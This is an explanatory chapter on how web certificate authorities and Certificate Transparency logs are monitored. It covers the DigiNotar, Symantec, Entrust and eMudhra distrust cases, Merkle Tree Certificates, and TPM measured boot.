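The network company Cloudflare runs a public DNS service at the address 1.1.1.1, which millions of devices use. An attacker who had a certificate for that address and could intercept a user's traffic could pose as the service and send the user to false websites. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) reports that the Croatian CA Fina issued twelve such certificates without permission between February 2024 and August 2025. By Cloudflare's timeline, Fina revoked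 five of them within 33 minutes. The other seven stayed valid for 9 to 102 days each, and there were about 144 days in total when at least one certificate was usable.

All twelve certificates were in public logs, but the first public notice in Cloudflare's timeline is a post on the forum Hacker News on 1 September 2025, more than 18 months after the first certificate was issued. Cloudflare's staff misjudged two reports sent to its vulnerability programme on 2 and 3 September, and reacted only to a later message on a public mailing list. On 3 September Zhang (2025, *Incident Report*) told Mozilla's security policy list that three certificates were still valid. Microsoft blocked the certificates that evening, and Fina revoked the last of them the next morning.

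Cloudflare runs logs and sells a service that includes alerts about unexpected certificates. It admitted that its monitor did not raise alerts for certificates issued to IP addresses, that its filters could not pick out suspicious certificates from the huge number it orders, and that the resulting noise had led it to leave alerts off for some of its own domains.

Fina said that it had issued the certificates for internal testing and had destroyed the private keys. Cloudflare could not verify this, but found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates. Microsoft included Fina in its root store, but Chrome, Android, Apple and Mozilla did not. Cloudflare called the discovery lucky because most DNS programs do not require certificates to be logged, so unlogged certificates would still have worked in programs that trusted Fina.

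The case is strong evidence that a log protects a domain only if someone reads it and acts. Facebook did better in early 2016, when its monitor found two certificates for fb.com subdomains that a contractor had ordered without the security team's approval. Logs also helped expose problems at the CAs Symantec and eMudhra.

The logs are too large to read without software. Infobae's *Chrome mostrará advertencia en páginas web con ciertos certificados de seguridad* (2026) cites a count by the site ctlogs.dev of 629.3 million new certificates in November 2026, or roughly 240 a second. The logs also let anyone estimate in advance how much disruption a change in browser policy will cause. Google had just announced that Chrome would stop trusting CA keys of a common type, ECDSA P-256, on 15 March 2027, and the same count showed that 27.5% of November's certificates came from issuers with such keys.

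### When a log operator cheats

A timestamp is a log operator's promise to add a certificate to the log, and the browser relies on the operator to keep it. The browser's list of accepted logs is therefore another root store, and the same browser makers choose what goes on it. A dishonest log operator can do less damage than a dishonest CA because it can't issue certificates. But if the two cooperate, the operator can sign a timestamp for a false certificate and never add it to the log.

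IETF's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021), a draft of the revised standard, offers a remedy by letting anyone who has seen a timestamp later demand an inclusion proof. If the log can't supply one, that is evidence against the log. But a browser that asks for a proof reveals to the log's operator which site its user visited. Chrome has instead checked a small sample of timestamps, initially from users who agreed to share security data with Google.

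A log's operator can also pass inclusion checks by keeping two versions of the log, an attack known as a split view. In the toy example, the operator shows the victim a tree with root hash 84, in which a false certificate replaces F, and shows everyone else the honest tree, with root hash 66. Every proof within each version is correct, so detecting the fraud requires comparing the two tree heads, which have the same number of entries but different root hashes. Both have the log's signature, so together they prove the fraud to anyone.

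One proposed remedy is gossip, in which browsers, websites and monitors exchange the tree heads and timestamps they have seen. Browser makers never adopted the proposals. Sharing the timestamps reveals browsing habits, and an attacker who controls the victim's connection can block the exchange.

The alternative is to use witnesses, which are independent organisations that cosign tree heads. A witness remembers the last tree head it signed for each log and signs a new one only after checking a proof that entries have only been added to the log since then. It doesn't have to read or store any certificates, so running one costs little. Sigsum, a log system for software signatures, already requires these cosignatures, and they would work just as well for a log of AI audit reports.

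If a browser requires k cosignatures from a group of n witnesses, two conflicting tree heads need 2k cosignatures in total, so at least 2k − n witnesses must have signed both. When the browser requires three out of five, a split view therefore needs at least one dishonest witness. If it requires only two, the log can show one version to two witnesses and another to two others without any of them breaking the rules.

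Browsers that enforce CT today require a certificate to carry timestamps from at least two logs, but they don't require witnesses. Chrome also requires that different organisations run the logs. A false certificate then stays hidden only if every log that signed for it misbehaves. The logs are less independent than this suggests, since several operators are also CAs. Google runs a CA and several logs, and also decides which CAs and logs Chrome trusts.

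Requiring several timestamps also makes it easier to retire a log. When Chrome retires one, its earlier timestamps can still count as long as the certificate has another from a log in good standing, so websites keep working. Browser makers have retired logs for quite different faults:

- In November 2016 Google's own Aviator log failed to add some entries within the promised 24 hours.
- In May 2020 intruders broke into a DigiCert log and may have reached its signing key.
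- In June 2021 a single bit changed in DigiCert's Yeti 2022 log, probably because of a hardware fault. The log had already signed a tree head containing the wrong hash, and DigiCert could not correct it without breaking the append-only rule.

None of these was a split view. The mathematics is so strict that one wrong bit among millions of entries ended the Yeti log's use.

### Static logs

Logs of the original design are expensive to run because the server has to look up entries and calculate proofs on request. A static log publishes its tree as ordinary files, called tiles, each holding up to 256 hashes. Anyone who wants a proof downloads the relevant tiles and assembles it. For a log with a billion entries, this means downloading about four 8-kilobyte tiles instead of a 960-byte proof, but the operator can serve the files from cheap storage. A static log also adds each entry before returning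 the timestamp, which removes the 24-hour delay.

Static logs use the same proofs as the original logs. In a developers' discussion, *reference code for validating Merkle consistency proofs* (2025), one participant pointed to the same checking code in a client for original logs and a client for static ones. Let's Encrypt, the non-profit CA, has moved its own logs to the static design.

### Merkle Tree Certificates

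A secure connection normally involves two public keys and at least five signatures, with one by the server, one on each of two certificates, and two on the timestamps. Quantum computers may eventually be able to forge today's signatures, and the replacements are larger. Cloudflare's *Keeping the Internet fast and secure* (2025) gives 2,420 bytes for a signature under ML-DSA-44, one of the new standard schemes, against 64 bytes under ECDSA P-256. A public key grows from 64 bytes to 1,312. The total size of the signatures and keys would therefore rise from 448 bytes to 14,724.

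Merkle Tree Certificates (MTCs) reduce the number of signatures by making the log part of issuance. The news site LWN describes this as inverting the relationship between CAs' signatures and the logs. An MTC comes about as follows:

1. The CA checks control of the domain and adds an entry to a log that it runs itself.
2. At regular intervals the CA signs a hash covering a large batch of entries, and by doing so states that it issued all of them.
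3. Other organisations check the log and add their cosignatures. Some of them, called mirrors, also keep a public copy.
4. The website receives its entry with an inclusion proof. The certificate either carries the signatures or leaves them out.
5. A browser can accept a certificate without signatures if it has already received the batch's hash through its regular updates. It recalculates the hash from the entry and the proof, and compares the two.

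Because the certificate carries no signatures, the main data it adds to the connection is the proof. The longest proof in the first trial was 512 bytes (16 hashes), and Valenta, in *MTC experiment early results*, expected 700 to 800 bytes for the whole web. A proof of that size, plus the server's own key and signature, comes to about 4,500 bytes.

Google's *Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS* (2026) claims that an MTC cannot be issued without including it in a public tree. The mathematics guarantees only that the certificate is in some tree, and the cosignature requirement stops a CA from using a secret one. *Chrome MTC Testing and Validation Trust Store* (Clements, 2026) says that Chrome will require at least two cosignatures on a certificate that carries signatures, one from the CA and one from a recognised mirror. For certificates without signatures, Google's servers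 will check that mirrors have copied the log. A dishonest CA could still show different logs to two honest mirrors, since Chrome needs only one of them to sign. But anyone can read both copies, and Chrome plans to monitor whether they are consistent. Apple requires three cosignatures, according to *Apple MTC Policy Raises the Bar for Post-Quantum PKI* (Ivezic, 2026).

The new logs may also delete old entries. Chrome's test rules require logs to keep an entry available for only 14 days after the certificate expires, and certificates last at most 47 days. If Fina had issued its first certificate under those rules, the entry could have disappeared by late April 2024, about 16 months before anyone reported the problem. Anyone who wants to investigate old certificates will have to keep their own copies.

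The first trial, run by Cloudflare and Chrome, covered 1,000 domains and half the users of recent Chrome test versions. It was cautious, backing up every MTC with an ordinary certificate and using conventional signatures. According to slides published by transparency.dev, a site about such logs, no outside organisation witnessed or mirrored the log. The trial could therefore measure speed and reliability, but not how well cosigning works.

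By December 2026 wider tests were under way. In *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome*, Google expected MTCs to be available "very early next year" and reported that most other major browsers had announced support. Google plans to begin with existing log operators in the first quarter of 2027 and to set up the process for admitting other CAs in the third quarter. Cloudflare has applied to become a CA and scheduled its first production MTCs for the first quarter of 2027, according to Help Net Security's *Post-quantum website certificates from Cloudflare are scheduled for early 2027* (2026). Let's Encrypt was aiming for a test service in late 2026 and a production-ready one in 2027, according to Help Net Security's *Let's Encrypt works toward post-quantum certificates at web scale*.

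Google also suggests that continuous public monitoring could replace the annual audit of CAs. Unlike an audit, monitoring can cover every certificate, but it can't show who has access to the CA's keys or whether the CA really checked that an applicant controlled a domain. Google suggests exploring ways to publish lasting proof of each domain check, so that outsiders can repeat it. Someone would still have to visit the CA to check how it protects its keys.

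## How certificate authorities failed and were removed

When an audit, a log or an outsider reveals a serious fault at a CA, the root programmes must decide whether to keep accepting its certificates. Distrust, the decision to stop accepting some or all of them, protects users but breaks the websites of customers who did nothing wrong. Browser makers distrusted DigiNotar after an intrusion, Symantec after years of careless issuing, Entrust for handling its mistakes badly, and eMudhra after it published certificates for keys anyone could guess.

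### DigiNotar, 2011

The Dutch CA DigiNotar sold website certificates and also issued certificates for the Dutch government. Prins (2011), in *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach*, an interim report by the security company Fox-IT, gave this sequence of events:

- *17 June.* An intruder leaves the earliest traces on DigiNotar's servers.
- *10 July.* The intruder creates a certificate that is valid for every name directly under google.com.
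- *19 to 27 July.* DigiNotar's daily security check finds 128 false certificates, and further searches find 129 and then 75 more. DigiNotar revokes all 332 without a public announcement.
- *28 July.* DigiNotar finds evidence that computers in Iran have been checking the status of false certificates.
- *4 August.* Use of the google.com certificate rises steeply.
- *27 August.* The google.com certificate comes to light. The first known public mention is a post on a Google forum by a user in Iran.
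- *29 August.* The news spreads, and DigiNotar revokes the certificate at 19:09.

The user in Iran had seen a warning in Chrome because the certificate's key was not among the browser's built-in pins for Google's sites. Browsers without those pins accepted the certificate. DigiNotar had missed the certificate because its records had no entry with that serial number. Discovery therefore depended on Google making both the website and the browser, and on someone reporting the warning.

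DigiNotar's revocation server also approved forged certificates that DigiNotar didn't know about. Through the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), a browser can check a single certificate with a CA instead of downloading the CA's whole revocation list. The server answers "good", "revoked" or "unknown". DigiNotar's server normally returned "good" for any serial number it had no record of. On 1 September it was reconfigured to return "revoked" for those numbers.

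Fox-IT could still estimate the damage from the queries. Those about the google.com certificate had come from about 300,000 internet addresses, more than 99% of them in Iran. The number of people affected could be higher or lower, since a household can share one address and a person can use several. The count also omits software that never sends such queries. Whoever held the certificate could have read the victims' email and copied the login cookies that keep a user signed in, so Prins advised all users in Iran to log out and change their passwords.

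Fox-IT found 531 false certificates, including 26 for all names under google.com and 25 for www.cia.gov. The CA servers stood in a room shielded against electronic eavesdropping, but staff could reach them over the office network. The servers all belonged to one Windows domain, so a single username and weak password gave access to all of them. According to Fox-IT's final report in 2012, the intruder had controlled all eight CA servers. The intruder had also deleted log entries on some of them, so nobody could be sure the list of 531 was complete.

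For that reason, blocking the known forgeries was not enough, so browser makers removed DigiNotar's roots within days. Many Dutch government sites needed new certificates at once, so Microsoft held back its update in the Netherlands for a week at the government's request. The delay kept those sites working but left Dutch Windows users exposed for longer. DigiNotar went bankrupt on 20 September, 22 days after the public disclosure.

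The CA/Browser Forum later prohibited revocation servers from returning "good" for certificates the CA never issued, and adopted security rules for CAs' networks. The case also led to a larger change, Certificate Transparency.

### Symantec, 2015 to 2018

In September 2015, Google found an unauthorized certificate for google.com in the public logs. Thawte, a Symantec CA brand, had created it during a test. Symantec dismissed the employees involved and reported 23 test certificates. After Google found more, Symantec raised its count to 164 certificates for 76 registered domains, plus 2,458 for unregistered domains. A test certificate for a registered domain works like any other, so it is harmless only as long as nobody misuses its private key. In response, Google required Symantec to log every certificate it issued from June 2016 onward.

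That requirement exposed a larger problem. In January 2017 the researcher Andrew Ayer searched the logs and found more certificates that no domain owner had requested. Symantec had allowed four outside companies to check applicants and issue certificates in its name, and had supervised them poorly. In March Sleevi announced on behalf of Chrome that at least 30,000 certificates were in doubt. Symantec replied that 127 had been wrong, but it was counting proven errors, while Chrome was counting certificates that relied on the outside companies' checks. Chrome's figure is more useful to a relying party, which cannot tell whether the checks behind a certificate were done well.

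Symantec had issued more than 30% of all valid website certificates in early 2015, so removing its roots overnight would have broken a large part of the web. Google and Symantec eventually settled on a phased plan:

1. By December 2017, another CA's systems had to take over issuing under Symantec's brands.
2. In April 2018, Chrome stopped accepting Symantec certificates issued before June 2016, when compulsory logging began.
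3. In October 2018, Chrome stopped accepting everything else from Symantec's old systems.

DigiCert, a competitor, bought the business for about $950 million and replaced customers' certificates. Even with this much notice, some site owners did nothing. Mozilla postponed its own last step from October to December 2018 because more than 1% of the million most popular websites still had certificates that Firefox would have rejected.

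In 2018, Chrome extended its logging requirement to all CAs. The Baseline Requirements now also forbid CAs from outsourcing domain-control checks.

### Entrust, 2024

On 27 June 2024 Google announced that Chrome would stop accepting new certificates from Entrust, although there had been no stolen key or intrusion. 9to5Google's *Chrome will distrust CA certificates from Entrust later this year* (2024) reproduces Google's reasons, which were six years of compliance failures, broken promises to improve and no measurable progress. Mozilla had published a long list of Entrust's incidents from March to May that year. According to an article reposted by SoylentNews, the Mozilla community criticised Entrust's first reply harshly, and Entrust then acknowledged failures in its procedures.

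In one of the incidents, Entrust had issued about 26,000 certificates without a required link to its practice statement. The rules gave it five days to revoke them, but Entrust at first kept issuing them and argued that revocation would hurt its customers more than the missing link did. A root programme sees little of what happens inside a CA, and relies on it to report its own faults and follow the rules even when doing so is expensive. Entrust's argument was reasonable taken alone, because no attacker could exploit the omission, but a CA that misses the deadline for a harmless error gives some reason to expect that it would also miss the deadline for a dangerous one.

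Google could remove Entrust gradually because it had no reason to think that Entrust's existing certificates were false. Mynavi News' *Google、認証局EntrustをChromeの信頼リストから除外へ* (2024) lists the nine affected roots and describes the rule. Chrome rejects a certificate if its earliest log timestamp is later than the cut-off, which Google first set at the end of October and later moved to 11 November. Older certificates work until they expire.

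The log timestamp matters because a CA sets the start date in its certificates itself and can backdate it. The Chinese CA WoSign, which Mozilla began to distrust in 2016, had backdated certificates to avoid the ban on SHA-1. A CA can't backdate a log's timestamp without the log operator's help. Distrust based on log timestamps works only in software that checks them. It would be the wrong response to a stolen key because it leaves older certificates in use.

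Customers had more than four months to move, and companies could keep accepting Entrust's certificates on their own machines. Entrust told reporters that it was disappointed and remained committed to the business, but in early 2025 its competitor Sectigo took over its public certificate business, according to Biometric Update's *eMudhra cryptographic failure raises questions about digital identity trust*. Mozilla has since required CAs to keep and test a plan for revoking many certificates at short notice.

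### eMudhra, 2026: private keys below 256

On 17 October 2026 a researcher known as Wayne checked the certificates in the CCADB, the database that the root programmes share, and found eight intermediate certificates from the Indian CA eMudhra whose private keys he could work out. Help Net Security's *eMudhra security blunder left trusted CA signing keys exposed to anyone* (2026) reports that he proved it by signing the message "We have a problem here – Wayne" with each key. Six of the eight could be used to issue certificates for websites, and all four major root programmes accepted those six. The other two could be used to issue certificates to makers of Windows software.

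The keys were for elliptic-curve signatures, which work differently from RSA. The private key is a whole number, d. The public key is a point on a published curve, found by adding together d copies of a fixed starting point, G. Calculating this point from d is quick, but nobody knows a practical way to recover a large d from the point. On the curve that eMudhra used, P-384, d can be almost any number up to about 3.9 × 10<sup>115</sup>. The best known general attack needs about 2<sup>192</sup> steps, which would take around 2 × 10<sup>41</sup> years at a billion steps a second.

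All of eMudhra's eight numbers were below 256. The security researcher Scott Helme recovered 4, 56 and 115 among them, and the largest was 237. An attacker needed only three steps:

1. Read the public key from the certificate, which is a public document.
2. Calculate G, 2G, 3G and so on, and compare each result with the public key.
3. Stop at the first match. The number of copies of G is the private key.

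This takes at most 255 comparisons, and only four for the key 4. A program that makes only 1,000 comparisons a second would finish in about a quarter of a second. The chance that a sound key generator would produce such a small number is about 1 in 10<sup>113</sup>, so bad luck can't explain even one of these keys.

### What went wrong in the key ceremony

eMudhra had generated sound keys in its key ceremony on 30 April 2025 and then damaged copies of them. It wanted to use the keys at sites in the United States and Europe, where the hardware security modules (HSMs) would come from a different manufacturer. Mahadik (2026), in *eMudhra security incident*, summarised the company's full report of 10 November, which describes a rehearsal for the move:

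1. The HSM generated 16 key pairs, eight for elliptic-curve signatures and eight for RSA.
2. Staff switched off the HSM's government-approved security mode and ran a script that they had written in Python. The script exported each key in encrypted form, decrypted it and read the value back.
3. For the elliptic-curve keys, one line of the script kept only the first byte. A P-384 private key has 48 bytes, and a single byte can only hold a number from 0 to 255.
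4. The script stored the shortened keys beside the originals, with almost identical labels.
5. Staff picked the shortened keys when they prepared the certificates for signing.

eMudhra was in a hurry. New rules would apply to intermediate CAs from 15 June 2025, and the company wanted Sectigo to cross-sign its intermediates before then. Sectigo did so in May. This gave each intermediate a second chain, which ended at a Sectigo root.

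The weak keys produced valid signatures, so ordinary tests passed. In its incident report, quoted by iTnews, the company conceded that "Nothing in the ceremony tested CA key strength" and that nobody compared the certified keys with the originals. It added that the Baseline Requirements did not demand such a check. Either test would have caught the fault. To compare the keys, someone need only record the hash of each public key when the HSM generates it and look for the same hash in the finished certificate.

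### A warning in 2025 and two clean audits

eMudhra had a chance to find the fault within weeks. On 29 May 2025 it published revocation lists for the six website intermediates, and none of the signatures matched the certificates. Mozilla Bugzilla's *eMudhra* (2025) records what followed. Sectigo sent a warning on 3 June, but eMudhra's mail filter quarantined it. A second message on 5 June got through, and eMudhra published corrected lists the next morning.

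eMudhra told Mozilla that a manual process had used the wrong key configuration. It promised automatic signing and an automatic check of every signature, and Mozilla closed the case that summer. Given what is now known about the ceremony, the likely explanation is that eMudhra had signed the lists with the sound original keys while the certificates contained the public halves of the weak copies. Apar Gupta of the Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, told NDTV's *eMudhra Security Lapse Raises Questions Over Audits, Cybersecurity Oversight* that eMudhra then signed the lists again with the weak keys. The mismatch disappeared, and so did the only visible symptom. The promised check could not have helped, because it tests whether a signature fits a certificate, and the signature of a weak key does.

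Nobody who reviewed the report in 2025 seems to have asked why there were two sets of keys. The certificates then passed two annual cycles of WebTrust audits. This is strong evidence that audits of procedure can miss a fault in the product, even when the product is public and testing it takes less than a second. Wayne found the fault 535 days after the ceremony, without access to eMudhra's premises.

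### Blocks within hours

eMudhra revoked the eight certificates on 18 October, within 14 hours of the report, according to The Free Press Journal's *eMudhra Apologises After Weak Keys Expose Eight Certificate Authorities*. Most browsers do not wait for a CA's own revocation list or query its OCSP server. A list can be days old, and an attacker who controls the victim's connection can block the query, after which most browsers accept the certificate anyway. Browser makers therefore send out block lists of their own.

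Mozilla's OneCRL is a list of revoked intermediate certificates that Firefox downloads in the background. The block for the six website intermediates went out through OneCRL and reached Firefox in under three hours, according to The Free Press Journal's *Why Did Apple, Google, Microsoft, & Mozilla Block Certificates*. Chrome's counterpart is the CRLSet, a short list that Google compiles. Mint's *eMudhra intermediate CA certificates compromised* (2026) notes that Google used it to block the public keys themselves. Blocking a key also blocks every cross-signed certificate for that key, including any the browser maker doesn't know about.

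Short lists are enough for intermediates, but not for the millions of revoked site certificates. Firefox covers those with CRLite, which compresses them into a set of filters. A filter here is a compact summary that recognises everything put into it but also flags some other items by mistake. Because the public logs list the certificates in use, Mozilla can find these mistakes in advance and correct them. Here is how the original design would handle an invented set of one million certificates, of which 10,000 are revoked, with filters that wrongly flag 1% of other items:

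1. Filter 1 holds the 10,000 revoked certificates. It also flags 9,900 of the 990,000 valid ones.
2. Filter 2 holds those 9,900. It also flags 100 of the revoked certificates.
3. Filter 3 holds those 100. It also flags 99 of the 9,900 valid ones.
4. Filter 4 holds those 99 and wrongly flags about one of the 100. One or two tiny filters deal with what remains.

Firefox checks a certificate against filter 1, then filter 2, and so on until a filter doesn't flag it. The certificate is valid if that filter is odd-numbered and revoked if it is even-numbered. Firefox does this lookup on the user's computer, so no CA learns which site the user visited.

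Apple blocked the eight eMudhra certificates on 19 October, and Microsoft blocked them on 20 October, the day the incident became public. The blocking disrupted no websites because, according to eMudhra, the eight intermediates had never issued a certificate to a customer. The browser makers would have faced a much harder choice if thousands of sites had depended on the intermediates.

### What the logs could rule out

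An attacker who knew one of the keys could have signed a certificate for any website at any time since April 2025. *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026), the site that accompanied the disclosure, reports that the public logs contained no certificates from these intermediates for that period, and concludes that users of Chrome, Firefox, Edge and Safari, which require log timestamps, could not have been attacked. This conclusion is well supported if the log operators were honest.

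The logs provide no evidence about software that doesn't require timestamps, such as many command-line tools, payment terminals and apps. They also provide none about the two intermediates for software signing, since the logging requirement applies only to website certificates. India's technology ministry nevertheless said that the effect on Indian websites and apps had been "very limited". Hindustan Times' *Centre orders probe as Indian firm's key-making error* points out that the ministry did not explain how it knew. No misuse had been confirmed as of early December, but that is only weak evidence that none occurred in the cases the logs don't cover.

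### Software that never receives a block

OneCRL and CRLSets protect only Firefox and Chrome. Many other programs take a plain list of root certificates from their operating system or a package, and cannot block a single intermediate. Mozilla therefore removed G3, the eMudhra root above the weak intermediates, from the open-source library it shares with other developers. Google scheduled the same removal from Chrome's store for 27 October. Removing G3 still leaves the second chain, which runs through Sectigo. Sectigo revoked its cross-signatures, but this has no effect on programs that ignore revocation and still have the Sectigo root in their store.

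The disclosure site lists updates for more than twenty packages, from Linux distributions to programming languages, and two of them were still pending when the incident became public. The Go programming language's developers added the eight intermediates to its certificate-checking code so that Go programs reject any chain containing them, but each program must first be rebuilt with the new version. On Apple's computers, Safari blocked the certificates from 19 October, but command-line tools such as curl and git kept accepting them until a later macOS update. A device whose maker no longer issues updates may accept them for years.

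### How the explanations changed

On 21 October India's computer emergency team, CERT-In, attributed the weak keys to "insufficient cryptographic randomness". On the same day eMudhra said that the original keys were random and a faulty script had produced weak copies, an explanation its later report supports. The difference matters to other CAs because a test of the random number generator would have found nothing wrong. Mozilla's early report mentions a batch of 24 intermediates, while eMudhra's full report mentions 16 key pairs, and this discrepancy is unexplained.

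eMudhra's most serious correction concerned the eight RSA keys. On 19 October one of its engineers told Mozilla that these keys had taken a different path through the code and were safe. In November the company withdrew that assurance. The script had not shortened the RSA keys, but it had held their secret parts in the ordinary memory of the ceremony computer, outside the protection of an HSM. There is no evidence that anyone copied them. But eMudhra could no longer show that nobody had, so it revoked the eight intermediates on 7 November. Unlike the weak keys, some of these had customers. One intermediate alone had issued 130 certificates, for universities, a county and eMudhra itself, among others.

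### Leaving the root stores

eMudhra (2026) announced on 22 October that its board had decided to leave the global market for website certificates. Website certificates brought in only about 1% of its revenue, but its shares fell by 40% in two days, according to Singh (2026), in *After certificate-key flaw, CERT-In flags fresh vulnerability in eMudhra*. The company estimated that about 30,000 customer certificates needed replacing.

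Mozilla at first kept eMudhra's older root, G1. After the company's decision to leave, the root stores set different terms for the certificates under it:

| Root store | Block on the eight weak intermediates | Treatment of the older G1 certificates |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 17 October | Rejects certificates issued after 16 November; accepts older ones until they expire |
| Firefox | 17 October | Same as Chrome |
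| Apple | 19 October | Rejects all from 30 November, whatever their date of issue |
| Microsoft | 20 October | Cut-off on 16 November; reports differ on whether older certificates still work |

iTnews reported that Microsoft would remove all ten remaining eMudhra roots on 16 November. Lautier, in *Safari bloque des sites légitimes ?*, wrote two weeks later that Microsoft, like Chrome and Firefox, rejects only newer certificates. Anyone who depends on such a certificate in Windows should test it.

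Apple's deadline hurt universities most. According to Lautier, about 60 of them, mainly in the United States, still had more than 8,000 unreplaced certificates in mid-November. Stanford and Cornell warned that some of their sites might stop opening in Safari, and the British health service sent hospitals a similar warning. Lautier defends the full cut-off, arguing that a CA with guessable keys should no longer be taken at its word, but criticises Apple for leaving the date out of its support notice. Rejecting the older G1 certificates improves security less than this argument suggests, because the weak keys were not part of that hierarchy. But eMudhra had already given one false assurance about which keys were safe, and Apple could not check the rest.

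Some owners seem to have missed the deadlines. The main case file, Mozilla Bugzilla's *eMudhra* (2026), links to reports from Firefox users that two Indian government sites would not load. eMudhra has hired the accounting firm KPMG to review the incident, with a report due by 4 December. On 1 December a co-founder said the review was still under way, according to Asianet Newsable's *eMudhra Hires KPMG to Assess Security Incident and Boost Controls*.

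### Whether a large CA is too big to remove

Symantec's size delayed its removal but did not prevent it. Google published its first proposal in March 2017, and Chrome took the last step in removing trust 19 months later. Browsers had removed DigiNotar's roots within days. During those 19 months, users kept relying on certificates issued after checks that Google considered inadequate, which was tolerable only because nobody had stolen Symantec's keys.

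The number of certificates is a poor measure of how hard a removal will be. Chrome plans to start rejecting P-256 CA keys a little over three months after Google announced the change. According to the count Infobae cites, this affects 173.2 million certificates from November 2026 alone, signed by 64 issuers, including Google's own CA. That is almost 6,000 times as many as eMudhra's customers had to replace. But these CAs can keep issuing certificates from other keys, and Google's CA began to switch within days. A site with automatic renewal may need to do nothing. A 90-day certificate issued on 30 November expires on 28 February, so if the CA has changed its key by then, the replacement arrives before the deadline. The universities had far fewer to replace, but someone had to find each certificate, order a replacement from another CA and install it.

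The claim is most plausible when a large CA loses control of keys in daily use. Browser makers would then have to either break a large part of the web or accept certificates that an attacker can forge. None of the four cases tested this. Short certificate lifetimes and automatic renewal make the first option less disruptive, and a site owner can prepare by setting up an account with a second CA.

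Removals also tend to make the remaining CAs larger. DigiCert took over Symantec's customers, Sectigo took over Entrust's, and eMudhra is offering its customers certificates from Sectigo. Each removal gets rid of a weak CA, but more websites would then be affected if one of the remaining CAs failed.

| | DigiNotar | Symantec | Entrust | eMudhra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What failed | Intruder controlled all CA servers | Test certificates for real domains; poorly supervised outside issuers | Repeated rule breaches and late revocation | Eight private keys below 256 |
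| Who noticed | A Chrome user in Iran | Google and an outside researcher, using the logs | Root programmes and the Mozilla community | An outside researcher |
| Time to discovery | 48 days for the google.com certificate | Days for the 2015 certificate; years for the outside issuers | Incidents were public for six years | 535 days |
| Form of removal | Roots removed within days | Phased, ending 19 months after the first proposal | New certificates rejected after a set date | Weak intermediates blocked within hours to three days; one root removed; cut-off dates for the rest |
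| Main cost | Emergency replacement of government certificates; bankruptcy | Replacement of up to a third of the web's certificates; sale of the business | Customers had over four months to move; sale of the business | About 30,000 certificates to replace; exit from the market |
| What changed | No "good" status for unissued certificates; network security rules; public logs | Logging for all CAs; no delegation of domain checks | Tested plans for mass revocation | No required test of CA key strength as of eMudhra's November report |

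## Proving what a machine booted with a trusted platform module

A website's certificate ties a key to a domain name, but does not show what software runs on the server that holds the key. It also does not show whether the visitor's own computer can be trusted, and an attacker may have added a root to that computer's root store. Checking either machine requires knowing which programs it started. Many PCs use both *secure boot* and *measured boot*. With secure boot, the firmware (software built into the machine) refuses to start programs that lack an accepted signature. With measured boot, the machine records a hash of each program in a trusted platform module (TPM) before running the program. The TPM is a security chip that can later sign a report of what it holds.

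### Refusing software and recording it

Windows PCs have had a standard form of secure boot, called Secure Boot, since Windows 8. The firmware checks the signatures on drivers and on the boot loader, the program that starts the operating system. The boot loader then checks Windows. Microsoft's *Windows Secure Boot certificate expiration and CA updates* (2025) describes four sets of entries in the firmware that control this:

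- The *Platform Key* usually belongs to the hardware manufacturer and controls changes to the next set.
- The *Key Enrollment Keys* (KEKs) belong to Microsoft and sometimes the manufacturer. Anyone who holds one can change the two lists below.
- The *allowed list* (DB) contains the certificates whose signatures the firmware accepts.
- The *disallowed list* (DBX) contains revoked certificates and programs.

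The allowed list is a small root store with the same weakness as a browser's. A valid signature shows who signed a program but doesn't show that the program is safe. In 2023 researchers found BlackLotus, malware that loads before Windows. According to Windows Latest's *Microsoft* (2026), it got past Secure Boot on fully updated Windows 11 machines by exploiting flaws in older boot loaders whose signatures Microsoft had not yet revoked. Measured boot would not have stopped those loaders from running, but it would have recorded their hashes.

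The Trusted Computing Group, an industry consortium, publishes the standard for TPMs. Its *Trusted Platform Module Library Part 1* (2019) allows a machine to enter any state, including an insecure one, but requires it to report that state accurately. Someone else then decides how to respond, so measured boot is useful to people who are not at the machine, such as a company deciding whether to let an employee's laptop onto its network.

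### Three roots, and why the first program is taken on trust

The Trusted Computing Group requires three roots of trust:

- The *root of trust for measurement* takes the first measurement. It is usually the main processor, running the first instructions after the machine is switched on.
- The *root of trust for storage* keeps the measurements where other software cannot overwrite them. This is the TPM's protected memory.
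- The *root of trust for reporting* signs reports of what is stored, using keys that never leave the TPM unprotected.

The TPM stores the hashes that programs send it and does not inspect the machine itself, so its record is only as accurate as what those programs send. Each program measures the next one before starting it, but no program runs before the first one to measure it. The first program sends the TPM a value identifying itself, but this proves as little as a root certificate's signature on itself, because a malicious first program could send the value of a legitimate one.

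The Trusted Computing Group notes that nobody can detect misbehaviour in these roots, but a buyer can find out how the manufacturer built them. A certificate can identify the TPM's maker and the security evaluation the TPM passed, and a second certificate can confirm that the computer's manufacturer installed it properly. Some processors also check the first firmware against a key that the manufacturer fixed in the chip. This moves the root from the firmware into the processor, which no earlier component checks.

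Some processors can also start a new chain of measurements without a restart. The processor protects an area of memory, measures the program there and runs it. The user then relies less on the firmware that ran earlier, but still relies on the processor.

### A register that can only accumulate

The TPM stores measurements in platform configuration registers (PCRs), of which a PC typically has 24. Software cannot write a value of its choice into a boot register. It can only send a measurement, which the TPM combines with what is already there:

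new value = hash(old value joined to measurement)

The toy rule from the certificate log can stand in for the hash: double the old value, triple the measurement, add the two and keep the remainder after dividing by 97. Suppose the register starts at 0, the boot loader's measurement is 20 and the operating system's is 35:

1. The firmware measures the boot loader and sends 20. The register becomes 2 × 0 + 3 × 20 = 60.
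2. The boot loader measures the operating system and sends 35. The sum is 2 × 60 + 3 × 35 = 225, which leaves 31.

The register's final value depends on which programs the machine measured and in what order. If the machine had sent 35 first, the register would have gone to 8 and then to 76.

Suppose an intruder has altered the boot loader, so that its measurement is 21. The firmware sends 21 before the loader runs, and the register becomes 63. The intruder then controls the machine, but the TPM has no command for removing a measurement. If the altered loader starts the genuine operating system and sends the system's true measurement, 35, the result is 2 × 63 + 3 × 35 = 231, which leaves 37 instead of 31. The loader could instead send a false measurement chosen to bring the register to 31. Under the toy rule 33 works, because 2 × 63 + 3 × 33 = 225, which leaves 31, but finding such a value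 is infeasible with SHA-256. Restarting the machine resets the register to 0, but the firmware then measures the altered loader again.

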